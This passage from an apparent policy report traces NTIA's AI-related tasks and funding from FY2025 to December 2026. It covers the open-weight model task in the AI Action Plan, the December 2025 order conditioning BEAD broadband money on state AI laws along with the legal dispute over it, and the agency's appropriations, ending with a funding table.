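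The AI literacy directive never took formal effect, because FY2025 had no joint explanatory statement to adopt House Report 118-582 or its Senate counterpart, Senate Report 118-198. The full-year law relied on the FY2024 terms, which included no AI instructions for NTIA. The agency could still add AI to its digital skills programs, and might have done so to please the committee.

The lab did not receive its $3 million, and it had lost its original policy basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. It is unclear how much of the lab NTIA had set up by then. NTIA could have paid for a small version from its general appropriation, after notifying the appropriations committees of any new office, but it would have had to take the money from existing programs.

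## Smaller budgets and new AI tasks, 2025 to December 2026

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, his administration gave NTIA two new AI tasks. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked the agency to promote open-weight models among smaller businesses. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump directed it to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Six weeks after that order, Congress cut NTIA's operating account from $57 million to $50 million.

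### From monitoring open models to promoting them

The revocation had little direct effect on the two 2024 reports, because NTIA had already finished them and they consisted of advice, which Trump did not need to repeal. But NTIA lost the presidential policy that might have turned the advice into a program. In Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI.

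The same order called for an action plan, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan presents open models as useful to startups, researchers and organizations with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American technology abroad. It lets developers decide whether to release a model's weights. It gave NTIA the task of bringing interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open-source and open-weight models.

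The task was only a partial reversal for NTIA, which had described many of the same benefits in 2024 but had also advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to restrict them. The plan assigned the closest equivalent of that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's renamed US AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

Holding meetings suits a small policy staff better than testing models would. The plan set no budget or deadline for the task and did not limit it to American models. If NTIA persuaded businesses to use open models, some might choose Chinese ones, which the administration was trying to displace.

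### The FY2026 request and the committees' answers

NTIA's *FY 2026 Budget as Presented to Congress* (2025) is dated June 2025, a month before the action plan and six months before the broadband order, so it could not have included a request for money for either task. It also left little money for a revived policy lab, because the administration requested $46 million for Salaries and Expenses, $11 million less than NTIA had in FY2025.

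The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) (House Report 119-272) recommended $46 million for Salaries and Expenses and $1 million for facilities, and described both amounts as equal to the administration's request. The Senate committee described its $2 million for facilities as equal to the request, so the two committees disagreed about what the administration had asked for.

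The NTIA section of the House report has eight paragraphs with headings. Six cover broadband, one covers spectrum and one covers training for technology professionals from developing countries. None mentions AI, and the previous year's direction on AI literacy is gone.

The committee had plenty to say about AI at other Commerce Department agencies:

- It urged the Bureau of Industry and Security to be cautious about limiting sales of American AI technology to major allies.
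- It directed the Patent and Trademark Office to remove any special requirements for patenting inventions made with AI's help.
- It recommended up to $10 million for NIST to evaluate advanced Chinese and American models.
- It directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and tests for AI safety, and to highlight the importance of testing models before release.

NTIA had recommended tracking how open and closed models compare. The House committee was also willing to pay for regular assessments of AI models, but it wanted NIST to use the $10 million to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models, forecast Chinese capabilities and find vulnerabilities in advanced systems.

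The Senate Appropriations Committee issued its report on 17 July 2025, six days before the action plan. The committee recommended $55 million for Salaries and Expenses, $9 million more than the House committee recommended two months later. The report's seven headed paragraphs on NTIA cover broadband, training and the network for first responders, but not AI. Like the House committee, the Senate committee asked the Patent and Trademark Office about inventions made with AI.

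The Senate committee also complained that the Commerce Department had not provided a substantive spending plan for FY2025. Without one, appropriators had less information about how NTIA was dividing its $57 million, including whether any of it still supported the policy lab. The committee responded by curtailing the department's authority to transfer money. It also proposed requiring 30 days' notice for reprogramming instead of 15 and lowering the threshold from 10 percent to 5.

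### The FY2026 law

Congress did not finish the bill on time, and the government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025. A continuing resolution then kept NTIA at its FY2025 rate until 30 January 2026. Negotiators settled on $50 million for Salaries and Expenses and $1 million for facilities, according to the bill text in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026.

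NTIA's operating account fell by 12 percent from FY2025, while funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security rose from $191 million to $235 million in the same law. NTIA's paragraph again provides a single sum and does not mention AI.

The $50 million appropriation may not reflect how much NTIA could spend. OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses*, a record of how the White House budget office released the money, lists two transfers of $25 million each into NTIA's operating account under section 544 of the law. Both came from the 2021 infrastructure law, one of them from the middle-mile broadband program. If these transfers were added to the appropriation, NTIA had about $100 million for operations, but if they funded it, Congress provided the $50 million largely by reusing old broadband money.

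Lawmakers also ordered NTIA to brief Congress within 30 days on its plans for all remaining BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Law Allocating $51M for NTIA, Requires BEAD Funds Briefing* (2026). Trump had tied that money to state AI laws the month before.

### How the December 2025 order works

BEAD divides its money among the states and territories, mainly to build networks in places without good internet service. In June 2025, NTIA changed the rules and made states run another round of bidding, in which cheaper technologies such as satellite could compete more easily with fiber. The new plans cost much less than the states' allocations. Broadband Breakfast's *House, Senate Appropriators Would Provide NTIA $50 Million for FY2026* put the surplus at about $21 billion, roughly 400 times NTIA's yearly appropriation.

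The surplus is called non-deployment money because states would use it for purposes other than the main construction projects. The BEAD statute allows several such purposes, including programs that help people get online and any other use that NTIA finds necessary for the program's goals.

The order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, attached a condition to this money in two steps:

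1. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a review of state AI laws and identify the onerous ones. The review had to cover laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment.
2. The Secretary, acting through the head of NTIA, had the same 90 days to issue a notice setting the terms for the remaining BEAD money. States with laws on the list were to be ineligible for non-deployment money, as far as federal law allows.

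Suppose a state requires AI developers to publish safety information, and the Secretary lists that law as onerous. The state could still build the networks in its approved plan, but it would lose its share of the surplus unless it changed the law or won in court. NTIA could thus penalize a state for rules much like those NTIA's own accountability report had recommended to federal agencies. The two positions are compatible only on the view that the federal government alone should make such rules.

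### Arguments over the condition

The administration mainly argues that different rules in 50 states make AI harder to develop and sell, especially for startups. The order also required NTIA's notice to explain how these differing rules threaten BEAD. The reasoning is that faster networks are worth more if people can use AI services on them, so state laws that discourage those services reduce the return on federal spending. Supporters can add that the surplus exists because the administration changed the program, and that the condition does not affect construction money.

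State AI laws have a fairly weak connection to broadband. A law on biased hiring software, for example, has no obvious effect on the cost of laying fiber or the number of homes that get service. This matters legally as well as politically, because the Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on grants to states should relate to the federal interest in the program. The Court had also held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state such conditions unambiguously, and Congress wrote BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws.

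NTIA could cite its statutory discretion over how states use leftover money, but approving additional uses for a grant is different from disqualifying a state because of unrelated legislation. The agency would have a better case if it applied the condition only to AI laws that directly burden BEAD-funded networks, though that would defeat much of the order's purpose.

Opponents can also cite the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have tied new BEAD money to a pause in state AI regulation. The vote did not change existing law, so it does not settle what NTIA may do under the 2021 statute, but it does make it hard to argue that Congress wanted the condition.

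House appropriators had tried to attach a different condition to BEAD, a ban on state plans that influence broadband prices. For FY2026 they renewed the ban and adopted an amendment by subcommittee chairman Hal Rogers to tighten it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Appropriations Passes FY26 Budget Impacting NTIA*. The final FY2026 agreement dropped the ban. Unlike the AI condition, Rogers's condition at least concerned the service that BEAD pays for and went through a committee vote.

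Another objection is that residents who need devices, training or better connections would lose out because their state legislature passed an AI law. Supporters might reply that this gives legislators a reason to reconsider, as conditions on federal grants usually do.

### Waiting for the rules

The 90-day deadline was 11 March 2026. A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate subcommittee that the surplus would go to the states rather than back to the Treasury, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*. He told senators on 22 April that the department aimed to finish its guidance within two months.

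Lutnick testified to House appropriators the next day. Rogers asked when the guidance would be ready, and Lutnick did not repeat the two-month estimate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Little Talk of BEAD at Lutnick’s House Hearing* (2026). BEAD came up only occasionally, although the hearing was the appropriators' chance to question him about the FY2027 request.

By June, some members of Congress had lost patience and demanded formal guidance by 22 June. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), they called the delay "not only harmful" but unlawful. They argued that the BEAD statute requires NTIA to approve one final proposal from each state, covering both construction and other uses. If they are right, NTIA should not have separated the surplus from the rest of the grant, and would find it harder to impose new terms on the surplus alone.

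The Senate committee had taken a similar view of timing in July 2025, before the AI order. Its report that month supported the "prompt liquidation" of BEAD money to states in line with their approved plans. The statement was about speed in general, but withholding money over AI laws would be hard to reconcile with it.

The delay also left NTIA's most consequential AI task unfinished three months after the deadline. NTIA controls only part of the work, because the Secretary's review determines which states the condition affects. The work also needs grant lawyers more than it needs the technical staff NTIA had wanted for its policy lab.

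### Fiscal year 2027

The administration's April 2026 request for FY2027 was the first that could have included money for the two new tasks. It sought $9.748 billion for the whole Commerce Department, 12.4 percent less than the regular FY2026 appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

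The House Appropriations Committee approved *H.R. 8845* (2026) on 13 May by 32 votes to 28. The bill provides $46 million for NTIA's Salaries and Expenses and $1 million for facilities, the same amounts the committee recommended a year earlier. The total is $4 million below the FY2026 level. The bill sets aside no money for AI policy at NTIA and attaches no AI condition to the agency's funding.

The House Appropriations Committee's announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), lists 13 executive orders that the bill supports. One promotes exports of American AI technology. The list omits the order on state AI laws, which includes a task for NTIA that the committee could have funded. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission does not prove that the committee opposes the order.

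The House bill would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security from $235 million to $450 million, and the committee linked the increase to Trump's export control strategy. That $215 million increase is more than four times NTIA's proposed total.

The Senate Appropriations Committee had not held a markup by 12 November, when it released the text of five draft bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Its draft for Commerce, Justice and Science gives NTIA $50 million for Salaries and Expenses, the same as in FY2026 and again as a single sum (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The opening summary of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI research as a priority at NIST, the National Science Foundation and NOAA.

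Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and NTIA was operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* continues the FY2026 rates and conditions, which give NTIA $50 million a year for operations, or about $10 million for the ten weeks since 1 October. Another stopgap looked likely. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the committee, expected one lasting until February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested 31 March.

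A long continuing resolution would temporarily spare NTIA the House cut. It would also make a new AI program difficult to start, because continuing resolutions generally fund only existing activities.

### Five years of requests and appropriations

The first figure in each table cell is for Salaries and Expenses and the second is for facilities, both in millions of dollars. A dash means no figure is given.

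| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | 62.0 + 0 |
| 2024 | 109.7 + 7.6 | 54.0 + 0 | 60.0 + 2.0 | 57.0 + 2.0 |
| 2025 | 65.0 + 2.0 | 55.0 + 1.5 | – | 57.0 + 2.0 |
| 2026 | 46.0 + 1.0 (House) or 2.0 (Senate) | 46.0 + 1.0 | 55.0 + 2.0 | 50.0 + 1.0 |
| 2027 | – | 46.0 + 1.0 | 50.0 + – (draft) | Stopgap at the FY2026 rate |

The operating appropriation fell by 19 percent between FY2023 and FY2026, before adjusting for inflation. In each year from FY2024 to FY2026, Congress enacted $2 million to $4 million more for operations than the House committee had recommended. The administration's request changed more, dropping by $19 million between FY2025 and FY2026. Its earlier requests had exceeded what either chamber's appropriators would give, but its FY2026 request was lower than the amount Congress eventually provided.
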